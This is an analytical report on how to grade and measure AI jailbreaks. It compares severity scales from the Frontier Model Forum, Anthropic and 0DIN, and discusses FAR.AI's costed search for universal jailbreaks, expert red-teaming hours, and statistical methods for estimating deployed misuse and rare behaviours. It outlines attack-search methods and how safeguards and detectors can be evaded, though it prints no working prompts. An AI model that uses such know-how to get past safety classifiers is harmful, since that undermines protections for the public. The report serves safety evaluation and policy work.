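The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Kumari, the Forum calls version 1.0 an initial release, plans to test it against different jailbreaks, and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

The framework has four factors, each with a close counterpart in Anthropic's draft. Capability gain has the same name in both. "Capability scope" replaces breadth and covers how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is. "Ease of deployment" replaces ease of weaponisation, and "ease of discovery" replaces discoverability. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the scorer rates each factor from 0 to 3 and that the overall result combines severity with likelihood. Capability gain also sets a minimum and maximum for the result.

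The floor and ceiling are the most important change. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain has a special role only when it is zero, and above zero its points count the same as any others. A jailbreak that scores 4 on capability gain and 0 on everything else therefore starts at the same level as one that scores 1 on each of the four axes. The first produces expert-level attacks against a single vulnerability, takes great skill to use, and is known only to a trusted reporter. The second helps slightly with a few tasks and is moderately easy to find and use. Anthropic's scorer could raise the first, which is more dangerous, but only by using discretion.

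Under the Forum's rule, a jailbreak that offers little new can't be graded at the top of the scale just because it is easy and public, nor can one that offers a great deal be graded at the bottom just because it is obscure. This improves on Anthropic's method, which left these limits to the scorer's judgement.

One can reasonably argue for adding points, because expected harm is probability times size and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If every point on every axis tripled the risk, for example, adding points would be the same as multiplying risks. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind when it calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit". This would also explain why zero capability gain needs its own rule, since multiplying by zero gives zero, but no number of points on a logarithmic scale represents zero.

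The argument works only if a point represents the same increase in risk on every axis, and neither Anthropic's explanation nor the accounts of the Forum's framework offer evidence that it does. Nobody knows whether making a jailbreak one point easier to find raises the risk as much as making it one point more capable. Comparing ratings with later misuse would show whether it does, but the scales are so new that there has been little chance to make that comparison.

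An earlier scoring system shows how much the weights matter. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak out of 10 by adding four weighted fractions: the share of vendors affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects the technique works on (30%) and the fidelity of the answers (30%). In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity. It scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95. By the same formula, a jailbreak that worked everywhere but had only 10% fidelity would score 7.3. It would rank higher despite being nearly useless, because its broad coverage offsets its low fidelity. The formula leaves out capability gain, and capping the score based on that gain would prevent this kind of result.

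### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The score for Amazon's bypass depends almost entirely on capability gain. If Anthropic's retests hold, weaker models can do the same tasks and capability gain is 0. On Anthropic's scale, scoring stops there and the bypass is CJS-0. On the Forum's scale, a rating of 0 limits the score, so the other factors can raise it only slightly, if at all.

Suppose instead someone ran the harder test and found that the technique let Fable 5 find flaws that other public models miss. Capability gain might then be 3 out of 4 on Anthropic's scale, and the scorer would have to consider the remaining axes.

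Breadth would be above zero, because the technique worked on more than one flaw, but low, because the researchers did not get Fable 5 to run a whole attack. Ease of weaponisation would be moderate, because the rewording took little skill with AI models but the later steps were manual.

Discoverability is harder to score because Anthropic's criteria conflict. A technique so easy to find that it is effectively public gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. Amazon's bypass arguably met both descriptions in June. Amazon reported it privately, but it was a simple rewording that the company's researchers found within days of launch. The higher score makes more sense, because one reporter's silence doesn't stop other people from finding the same wording. Anthropic should probably reserve the 0 for techniques that are both confidential and hard to find.

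With those scores, the bypass would be well above CJS-0, and the ceiling under the Forum's scale would rise too. The same report can therefore be graded as informational or as a serious finding, depending on test results that nobody has published. For now, Anthropic's case for CJS-0 is the better supported of the two, but only for the tasks that Amazon demonstrated.

### Scoring a universal jailbreak

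A hypothetical jailbreak works on more than three quarters of harmful cybersecurity requests, which is FAR.AI's cutoff. It works on a model as capable as Fable 5, even for finding flaws that no other public model can find. Anyone who has the prompt can paste it in and get results on the first try. A researcher found it after months of specialist work and has told only the developer.

On Anthropic's scale, the jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, full marks for breadth and ease of weaponisation, and 0 for discoverability. If the researcher posted the prompt online, discoverability would rise to full marks and the jailbreak would be CJS-4, like the public prompt in Anthropic's example. While the prompt stays secret, the total is lower, possibly by enough to put the jailbreak one level lower, although the scorer could raise the level again if no repair was close.

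On the Forum's scale, the secret jailbreak scores 3 each for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and 0 for ease of discovery. The high capability gain sets a minimum severity rating, so secrecy can't lower it much. The table compares the cases using illustrative ratings on the Forum's four factors.

| | Fable 5 bypass, as demonstrated | Fable 5 bypass, if harder tests showed a gain | Universal jailbreak, secret | Universal jailbreak, public |
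|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Effect of capability gain on the Forum's rating | Ceiling keeps it low | Ceiling and floor both higher | Floor keeps it high | Highest on every factor |
| Anthropic's scale | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 | Near or at the top | CJS-4 |

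The two universal cases involve the same prompt and the same model, and differ only in whether the prompt has leaked. A developer that plans its response around the lower score is assuming that the prompt will stay secret until the repair is ready. When deciding whether to withdraw the model, the developer would be safer calculating both scores and estimating how likely the prompt is to leak before then.

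### A baseline that moves

Anthropic and others have compared the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity score for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. ProperSky's *what the 10 means on a cvss score*, an IT company's explainer, lists bands from no severity at 0 to critical at 9.0 and above. Anthropic uses similar names for its five levels.

Years after its discovery, Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10, because CVSS measures what a flaw lets an attacker do to an affected system. But a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell has dropped to CJS-0, because CJS measures what the jailbreak adds to tools that everyone has. Withdrawing a model today because it can find Log4Shell would protect nobody, since those tools can find it too.

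One remaining problem with a moving baseline is that it can hide gradual progress. Suppose each new generation of models is 10% better at hacking than the last. A jailbreak of any one generation adds little to what was already available, so each gets a low score, even though capability grows about 2.6-fold over ten generations. A scorer could guard against this by recording which models were compared and when, and by reporting what the jailbroken model can do in absolute terms alongside the gain.

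The baseline also changes when other developers' safeguards fail. FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own account of the test, concludes that overall security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models an attacker can access. Finding no universal jailbreak in a model doesn't prove that none exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

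Anthropic's draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline but doesn't specify whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts. If it does, bad safeguards at one company lower the severity score of jailbreaks at another. For example, if models A and B have the same abilities and attackers can jailbreak both, each jailbreak scores 0 because attackers could use the other model instead. Each developer can correctly argue that withdrawing only its own model would achieve nothing, but withdrawing or repairing both would take the ability away from attackers.

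0DIN's score rises when a technique works on several vendors' models, whereas Anthropic's measure falls. 0DIN's score is better for protecting the public from a technique that affects the whole industry, but Anthropic's measure is more useful for deciding what to do about one model while the others stay unchanged. A government with authority over several developers needs both measures.

Before either scale existed, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and suggested that common practices across companies might help. A shared framework lets companies use the same factors, but two scorers who choose different comparison models can still rate the same jailbreak differently.

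### Who does the scoring

A developer whose model might be withdrawn has a strong interest in a low score. Anthropic's rule that a level can only go up offers limited protection, because it applies only after points have been assigned. The developer chooses the tasks, the comparison models and the number of attempts, which determine whether capability gain is scored 0. A 0 there ends the scoring, so it is the score that would help the developer most. Outside researchers can have the opposite incentive, since a more severe finding brings them more attention and perhaps a larger reward.

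Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies under evaluation will have a credibility problem, just as a scoring system for software flaws would if software vendors ran it. The author would prefer to move the scale to an existing standards effort, and he considers the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a software security organisation, the most natural choice. He discloses that he is a founding member of that project. Its other founding members include people from the US standards agency NIST and the NSA, but also from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

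Moving the scale from Anthropic to the Forum helps less. It reduces the risk that every company will invent its own scale, but the Forum's members all build or sell frontier models and benefit if low ratings are the norm. Who maintains the scale may matter less than who runs the tests. Under either framework, an outside body could repeat the capability comparison with tasks it chooses. CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, would be an obvious candidate in the United States.

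### What a single score leaves out

Years of experience with CVSS suggest that scoring flaws individually misses what attackers can do by combining them. SC Media's *Stop patching by score*, an October 2026 commentary, describes two flaws in Cisco software. The first gave an outsider a privileged local account, and the second turned that account into full control of the device. The second flaw scored only 7.2, which the commentary treats as accurate for that flaw alone.

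Anthropic allows for this by letting the scorer raise the severity level when a jailbreak can be combined with other open findings. But a developer knows only about the findings people have reported to it. An attacker can use one company's model for the first half of a task and another's for the second, and neither company would see the combination.

A jailbreak's severity also depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly judges incidents by their consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. A customer can adjust a severity rating to suit its own systems, but a developer that withdraws a public model does so for every deployment. The developer could instead cut off only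 the riskiest deployments.

### From a severity level to a decision

Anthropic presents its scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss risk in consistent terms, and the Forum's scale is meant to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Neither sets a level at which a developer should withdraw a model.

A government could set its own threshold for ordering withdrawal, for example at CJS-4. This threshold would be based on the severity of a demonstrated bypass rather than on measured misuse, because none of the four axes records whether anyone has used the jailbreak to cause harm.

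For years, US federal agencies followed a rule of this kind for software, setting repair deadlines mainly by CVSS score. According to Resilient Cyber, a directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, BOD 26-04, replaced that approach with a decision procedure called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, because CVSS leaves out factors such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak score leaves out the same information, and withdrawing a model disrupts its users far more than patching software early.

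The public universal jailbreak would clearly trigger a CJS-4 rule, and the Fable 5 bypass, as Amazon demonstrated it, clearly would not. The rule would be hardest to apply when capability gain is in dispute. Officials would have needed the result of the harder test to use such a rule with confidence in June 2026, and they sent their order about a day after Amazon's warning.

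## Measuring how much effort a bypass takes

A severity grade describes what a jailbreak does for whoever has it, which is separate from how hard the jailbreak was to find. Both severity scales reduce that difficulty to a single discoverability score. Researchers can also measure it directly by the money, time or expert effort it takes to find a working jailbreak.

A demonstration proves that a safeguard can fail, and a misuse rate estimates how often people abuse a model. The effort a bypass takes measures how well the safeguard resists people who are trying to break it. A model that is easy to break may have a low misuse rate because few criminals have tried, while a well-funded group may still put in the effort to break a more resistant model.

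### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated attack costs for Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The FAR.AI team ran its tests in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. It collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

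The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half were technical requests with little or no legitimate use, however the user phrased them. The other half were less technical but more openly harmful.

The team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 54 of the 72 met FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak in that model and domain. Automated graders judged whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful content.

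| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Harmful requests answered without any jailbreak, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

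Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random attacks. The dollar figures come from the random search, so they overstate the cost to someone who knows which techniques tend to work.

The $58 and $278 figures are what FAR.AI spent on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but must check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore modelled an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests, tests those that pass on about 100, and stops at the first success. In the domains where the random search found universal jailbreaks, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

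The two methods give different results for where Grok 4.5 is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the average cost for cybersecurity at $24, the lowest of any domain. Under the second method, the modelled attacker's cost for cybersecurity is $206, the highest of any domain in which the search succeeded. This method discounts near-duplicates and jailbreaks that barely pass, so many of the cybersecurity jailbreaks may have been variations on one idea.

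Biology was the exception, as the random search found no universal biology jailbreak in either of the weaker models. FAR.AI's launch post claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in "every domain we tested", but the paper records no universal biology jailbreak for that model, even among the expert-guided attacks.

The missing biology jailbreaks may partly reflect grader errors. People checked 600 responses and found that the graders had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% cutoff. The misses can't have been entirely even, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. But finding nothing in biology is weaker evidence than finding nothing in cybersecurity, where the graders missed 11%. The jailbreaks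 that FAR.AI did count are stronger evidence, because the graders wrongly flagged only about 2% of harmless responses.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the result doesn't show how good the safeguards were in June. Every test request was harmful, so the test didn't measure overblocking, and a filter that blocked everything would have had a perfect score. Fable 5's outer filters did reject all 360 requests before the model wrote anything, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's filters let most of the chemical requests through and the model itself refused them.

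A developer can therefore increase the measured effort a bypass takes by widening the safety margin, but this also blocks more legitimate requests. In September, Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable in cybersecurity, though the company reported fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch.

### What an empty search can show

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate an average cost per jailbreak. The paper instead calculates a lower bound on that cost using the rule of three, a standard statistical result.

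Suppose a fraction *p* of the attacks in a pool are universal jailbreaks. The chance that *n* random attacks include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.003. A larger *p* would make that chance even smaller, so if researchers test 1,000 random attacks and find no universal jailbreaks, they can say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 0.003. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 333 attempts on average. Multiplying that by the cost of testing each attack gives the minimum cost, which the paper puts at $14,200.

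The paper describes $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, but it is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a working attack. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 attempts, for less than a third of the average cost. The paper gives the same figure for every model and domain in which it found no working attack, so the figure can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

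More importantly, the bound covers only attacks built from FAR.AI's 67 parts. The team left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which can be especially effective against well-defended models, because they cost too much to run at this scale. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The $14,200 figure can't be used to estimate costs for an attacker who uses that technique or invents something new.

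Other omissions make the figure too low. It covers the price of using the models but not the labour of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the cost of replacing accounts that a developer shuts down. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but not as absolute prices.

### Results in expert hours

Testers who look for jailbreaks by hand usually report the time they spent. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, the rule of three gives an average of at least about 330 hours per jailbreak, with 95% confidence.

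One tester may accomplish far more in an hour than another. The AI Security Institute found its partial jailbreak of Fable 5 in only a few hours. A total of 1,000 hours could include many people repeating the same simple attempts, so it is hard to interpret without knowing who the testers were and what they tried.

The total effort also depends on what counts as a successful bypass. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Accepting the claim would mean that some kind of bypass took a few days at most, but it would not change the estimate for universal jailbreaks unless the technique worked across a whole class of harmful behaviours.

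The AI Security Institute's tests are easier to compare because the same organisation has tested successive models. Although the institute still broke every system it tested, Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. That 42-fold increase is in line with the roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations reported in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

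An average for the whole model would hide large differences between fields. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes improvements in resistance to engineering investment, and FAR.AI's results fit that explanation, since the costs it measured for four leading models differed by more than a factor of 100.

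OpenAI and Anthropic treated the universal jailbreaks found by the AI Security Institute as faults to repair. The institute's biosecurity testing with the two companies in 2025 uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreak paths, and the institute says it helped fix critical ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes repeated rounds of testing, with daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic also gave the government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came to getting through. An outside attacker doesn't have these scores and would probably need more time.

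In the institute's April 2026 test of GPT-5.5, six hours of expert work produced a jailbreak that, according to OpenAI's system card, got harmful answers to every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave the institute prevented the testers from checking whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says those safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external testing, but that doesn't show whether they blocked the institute's jailbreak.

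Two months later, the US government ordered Fable 5 offline over a bypass that nobody had publicly shown to be universal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the GPT-5.5 jailbreak was found before launch and officials considered Fable 5 more dangerous. Even so, experts broke all of GPT-5.5's tested cyber safeguards with six hours of work, and the response was a patch that no outside tester had verified.

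### Violation rates on fixed prompts

A cheaper test runs the same set of prompts on every model and counts the harmful answers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes one by Scale AI, which red-teams models for developers and other clients. In September 2026, the company ran 1,849 prompts on six models. People wrote the prompts to cover eight types of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge recorded a violation when an answer was geared toward attack and specific enough to act on.

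The worst model, which had open weights, gave violating responses to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. These figures don't measure how often users misuse the models, because the prompts were a test set, not a sample of what users ask.

A model with a low violation rate can still be easy to jailbreak. When FAR.AI sent each of its 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one of the 360. But FAR.AI went on to find 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

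Scale AI's prompts are a harder test than plain requests because they include tactics for getting past refusals, but they can't reveal a weakness to a tactic that isn't in the set. A model could refuse all 1,849 prompts and still have a universal jailbreak that an attacker could find in an afternoon. Fixed prompts are better for checking whether a new version is worse than the last one, provided the developer hasn't trained the model on them.

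Scale AI, unlike FAR.AI, counts refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, and its testers write the same topic four ways to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Reporting the effort an attack takes alongside a test of this kind would show whether a developer had made attacks harder simply by blocking more requests.

### A cost threshold as a release rule

Regulators could use how much effort a bypass takes to decide which models a developer may release. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or readily discoverable attack from a defined set of accessible jailbreaks should reliably get practical help from a model in the five domains. FAR.AI chose attacks that other developers' deployed defences already stop, so a developer whose model fails has fallen behind what is known to be possible. Passing the standard doesn't certify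 that a model is secure.

The standard doesn't set a minimum cost for a jailbreak, but a regulator could add one by requiring that a specified search find no universal jailbreak for less than that amount. Timm and colleagues call safeguards weak if the cost is under $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above that. If a regulator required strong safeguards in every domain, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would each fail in four of the five domains.

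Whether a model passes a cost threshold can depend on the kind of attacker the regulator assumes. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimated cost of bypassing the cybersecurity safeguards is $581 if the attacker screens candidates cheaply first, and about $6,200 if the attacker tests every candidate in full. The safeguards would fail a $5,000 threshold in the first case and pass in the second. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the ranking of the models stayed the same. This supports using the estimates to rank models, but a regulator applying a threshold also needs the dollar amounts to be right.

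It is also unclear how expensive a jailbreak must be to deter misuse. A cost of $14,200 would deter a curious teenager but probably not a ransomware gang, which could use a universal jailbreak many times. Over 1,000 uses, the cost would be $14.20 per use.

The search may be a bigger obstacle than its dollar cost suggests, because it can attract the developer's attention. At FAR.AI's lower bound, an attacker would send nearly 2,700 requests, trying about 333 candidates on at least eight harmful requests each, and the developer could notice any of them. OpenAI, for example, reviews accounts that reach set levels of cyber risk and can suspend them. Attackers can spread the requests over many accounts, but that takes more work and leaves more to detect. A threshold based on the number of suspicious requests might therefore be more meaningful than one in dollars, at least for developers that monitor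 their models well.

A rule based on effort also needs a separate measure of how much capability a bypass gives attackers. FAR.AI did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 took little effort to find, but if Anthropic's retests are right, it gave attackers almost no added capability. A rule that counted every low-effort bypass would still have required withdrawing the model, while a rule limited to universal jailbreaks would have left it online, at least on the public evidence.

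### When an expensive jailbreak becomes public

If someone spends $14,200 finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can use it for free. Even if the model passed a cost threshold the day before and its safeguards haven't changed, the test result no longer reflects what an attacker would have to spend.

The developer can respond by blocking the published prompt. FAR.AI expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well for this reason, so it adapted the ideas behind them instead. It succeeded against two of the four models, which suggests that blocking the exact wording often leaves the underlying weakness in place. Attackers who could have copied the prompt with no effort must then adapt a known idea, which probably takes much less effort than inventing one.

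Old jailbreaks can also work on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bounty company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The decline suggests that Anthropic had fixed most of the known weaknesses, but anyone who already had one of the 11 didn't need to find a new one. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that models remain vulnerable, and the count doesn't distinguish minor jailbreaks from universal ones. Anthropic reports that, before launch, an external partner tried 30 public techniques on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests about planning or carrying out cyberattacks.

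To use an effort threshold after release, a developer would have to keep updating its estimate to reflect the easiest bypass available, including any already published. A public universal jailbreak that still works reduces the required effort to zero, so the model would fail any effort threshold as well as a demonstrated-bypass trigger. But if a skilled team found a universal jailbreak after months of work and told only the developer, a demonstrated-bypass trigger would require withdrawing the model, while an effort threshold could allow it to remain available as long as the jailbreak stayed secret and nobody found an easier one.

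## Measuring how often a deployed model is misused

FAR.AI's search and similar tests show how hard a model's safeguards are to break, but not how many people try to break them or how many succeed. That can only be learned from how people use the model after its release. A withdrawal rule based on measured misuse requires a numerical estimate, which is very easy to get wrong when misuse is rare, as the most serious kinds are.

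### What goes into a misuse rate

A misuse rate is the number of harmful uses divided by the total number of uses. The developer can get the total from its logs. Counting the harmful uses exactly would mean reading all the traffic, so the developer runs an automated detector over it and has people review some of the uses it flags. The detector is usually a classifier or a language model with written grading instructions.

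The developer also has to decide what counts as one use. Conversations are the easiest unit to sample, but an attacker can spread one crime over hundreds of conversations that each look harmless. Counting accounts keeps that activity together. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But such a count gives equal weight to an account used for a single request and one used for months of attacks.

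Attackers can also use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole access keys for AI services during several intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Counting misuse by account would attribute those attacks to a legitimate customer.

Counting completed attacks comes closest to measuring actual harm, but a developer often can't see whether an attack succeeded. Attacks also differ greatly in size. In another case in the same report, criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which could count as one attack or 200.

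### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model each week, and one in 100,000 is harmful. A detector catches 80% of the harmful conversations and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a detector this accurate would be good.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
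| Total | 100,799 | 99,899,201 | 100,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 100,799 flagged conversations are harmful, or about 0.8%. The detector flags only a small fraction of harmless conversations, but there are 100,000 times as many of them as harmful ones, so false flags outnumber correct ones by 125 to 1.

The number of flags is therefore a very poor estimate of misuse. So is the share of Fable 5 sessions that trigger a classifier (under 5%), especially since Anthropic deliberately set those classifiers to block many harmless requests.

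Human review helps, but at two minutes per flag, reading every flagged conversation would take about 3,360 hours a week, or 84 people working full time. The reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would add 1,000 harmless conversations to the 800 harmful ones and more than double the count.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

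A developer that knows how often its detector is wrong can work backwards from the share of conversations it flags. Let *p* be the true misuse rate, *s* the share of harmful conversations that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The flagged share *q* is the sum of the true and false flags:

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives the correction formula:

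*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, *q* is 0.100799%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 0.1%. The formula gives 0.000799% divided by 79.9%, which is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. This is correct, but the formula subtracts *f* from *q*, and the two are almost equal, so a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them.

Suppose the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%. The formula then gives about 13,500 harmful conversations a week, when the true number is 1,000. If the developer instead believes the rate is 0.11%, the formula gives about minus 11,500.

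The developer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.0004 percentage points to estimate the misuse rate to within 50% of its true value. That would require hand-checking a sample of roughly 240 million harmless conversations, which is more than two weeks of the model's entire traffic. An error in *s* distorts the estimate much less. If the developer believes that the detector catches 80% of harmful conversations and it really catches 40%, the estimate is half the true rate.

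A better method is to have people review a random sample of the flags. If *v* is the share of flags that are real, then *p* = *qv*/*s*, and the false-alarm rate is no longer needed. Reviewers who checked 10,000 of the flags in the example would find about 79 real ones. Allowing for chance, the estimate would be between 780 and 1,220 harmful conversations a week, as long as the reviewers are accurate and the developer is right about *s*.

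The developer still has to find out what the detector misses. In the example, that means finding 200 harmful conversations among almost 100 million unflagged ones. Developers can test a detector on attacks from red-teaming, but real attackers may use tricks the red-teamers didn't think of. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the misuse rate to judge a jailbreak. If the same classifier both blocks requests and counts misuse, a jailbreak that evades it lets more misuse through and keeps that misuse out of the count, so the measured rate could stay flat or even fall while the true rate rises.

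### When reviewers find nothing

Reading a random sample of conversations, whether or not the detector flagged them, can reveal cases the detector missed. Reviewers will often find no cases in the sample. The rule of three, which FAR.AI used for its empty searches, then gives an upper bound on the misuse rate of about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, where *n* is the number of conversations read. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the misuse rate *p*, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small.

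If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find nothing harmful, the rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as 0.03%. For a model with 100 million conversations a week, that means up to 30,000 harmful ones. To rule out more than 1,000 a week, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a case. To rule out more than ten a week, they would have to read 30 million. These numbers assume that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation. If they recognise only half, the upper limit for the 10,000-conversation sample doubles to 0.06%.

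The rule helps in interpreting what Anthropic has said about Fable 5. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, though it did find one case of illicit distillation. This is real evidence, because its investigators found plenty of malicious activity on weaker models over the same period, so they were looking and knew how to find it. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of conversations it checked or the share of attacks its detectors would catch, so nobody outside the company can use the finding to calculate an upper limit on the rate of misuse.

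### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Tests before release have the same problem, but worse, because a developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate what will happen at the larger scale, even if nothing goes wrong in the test.

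A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost always look safe in a test that tries it once. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. They then look at the riskiest requests in the test set and at how quickly the highest probability grows as the set gets larger.

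The highest elicitation probability grows fairly regularly with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer can make this forecast after testing only 1,000 requests. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the scores so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit a line through the ten highest.

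To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk among 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. For forecasts of the riskiest request, the figure was 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

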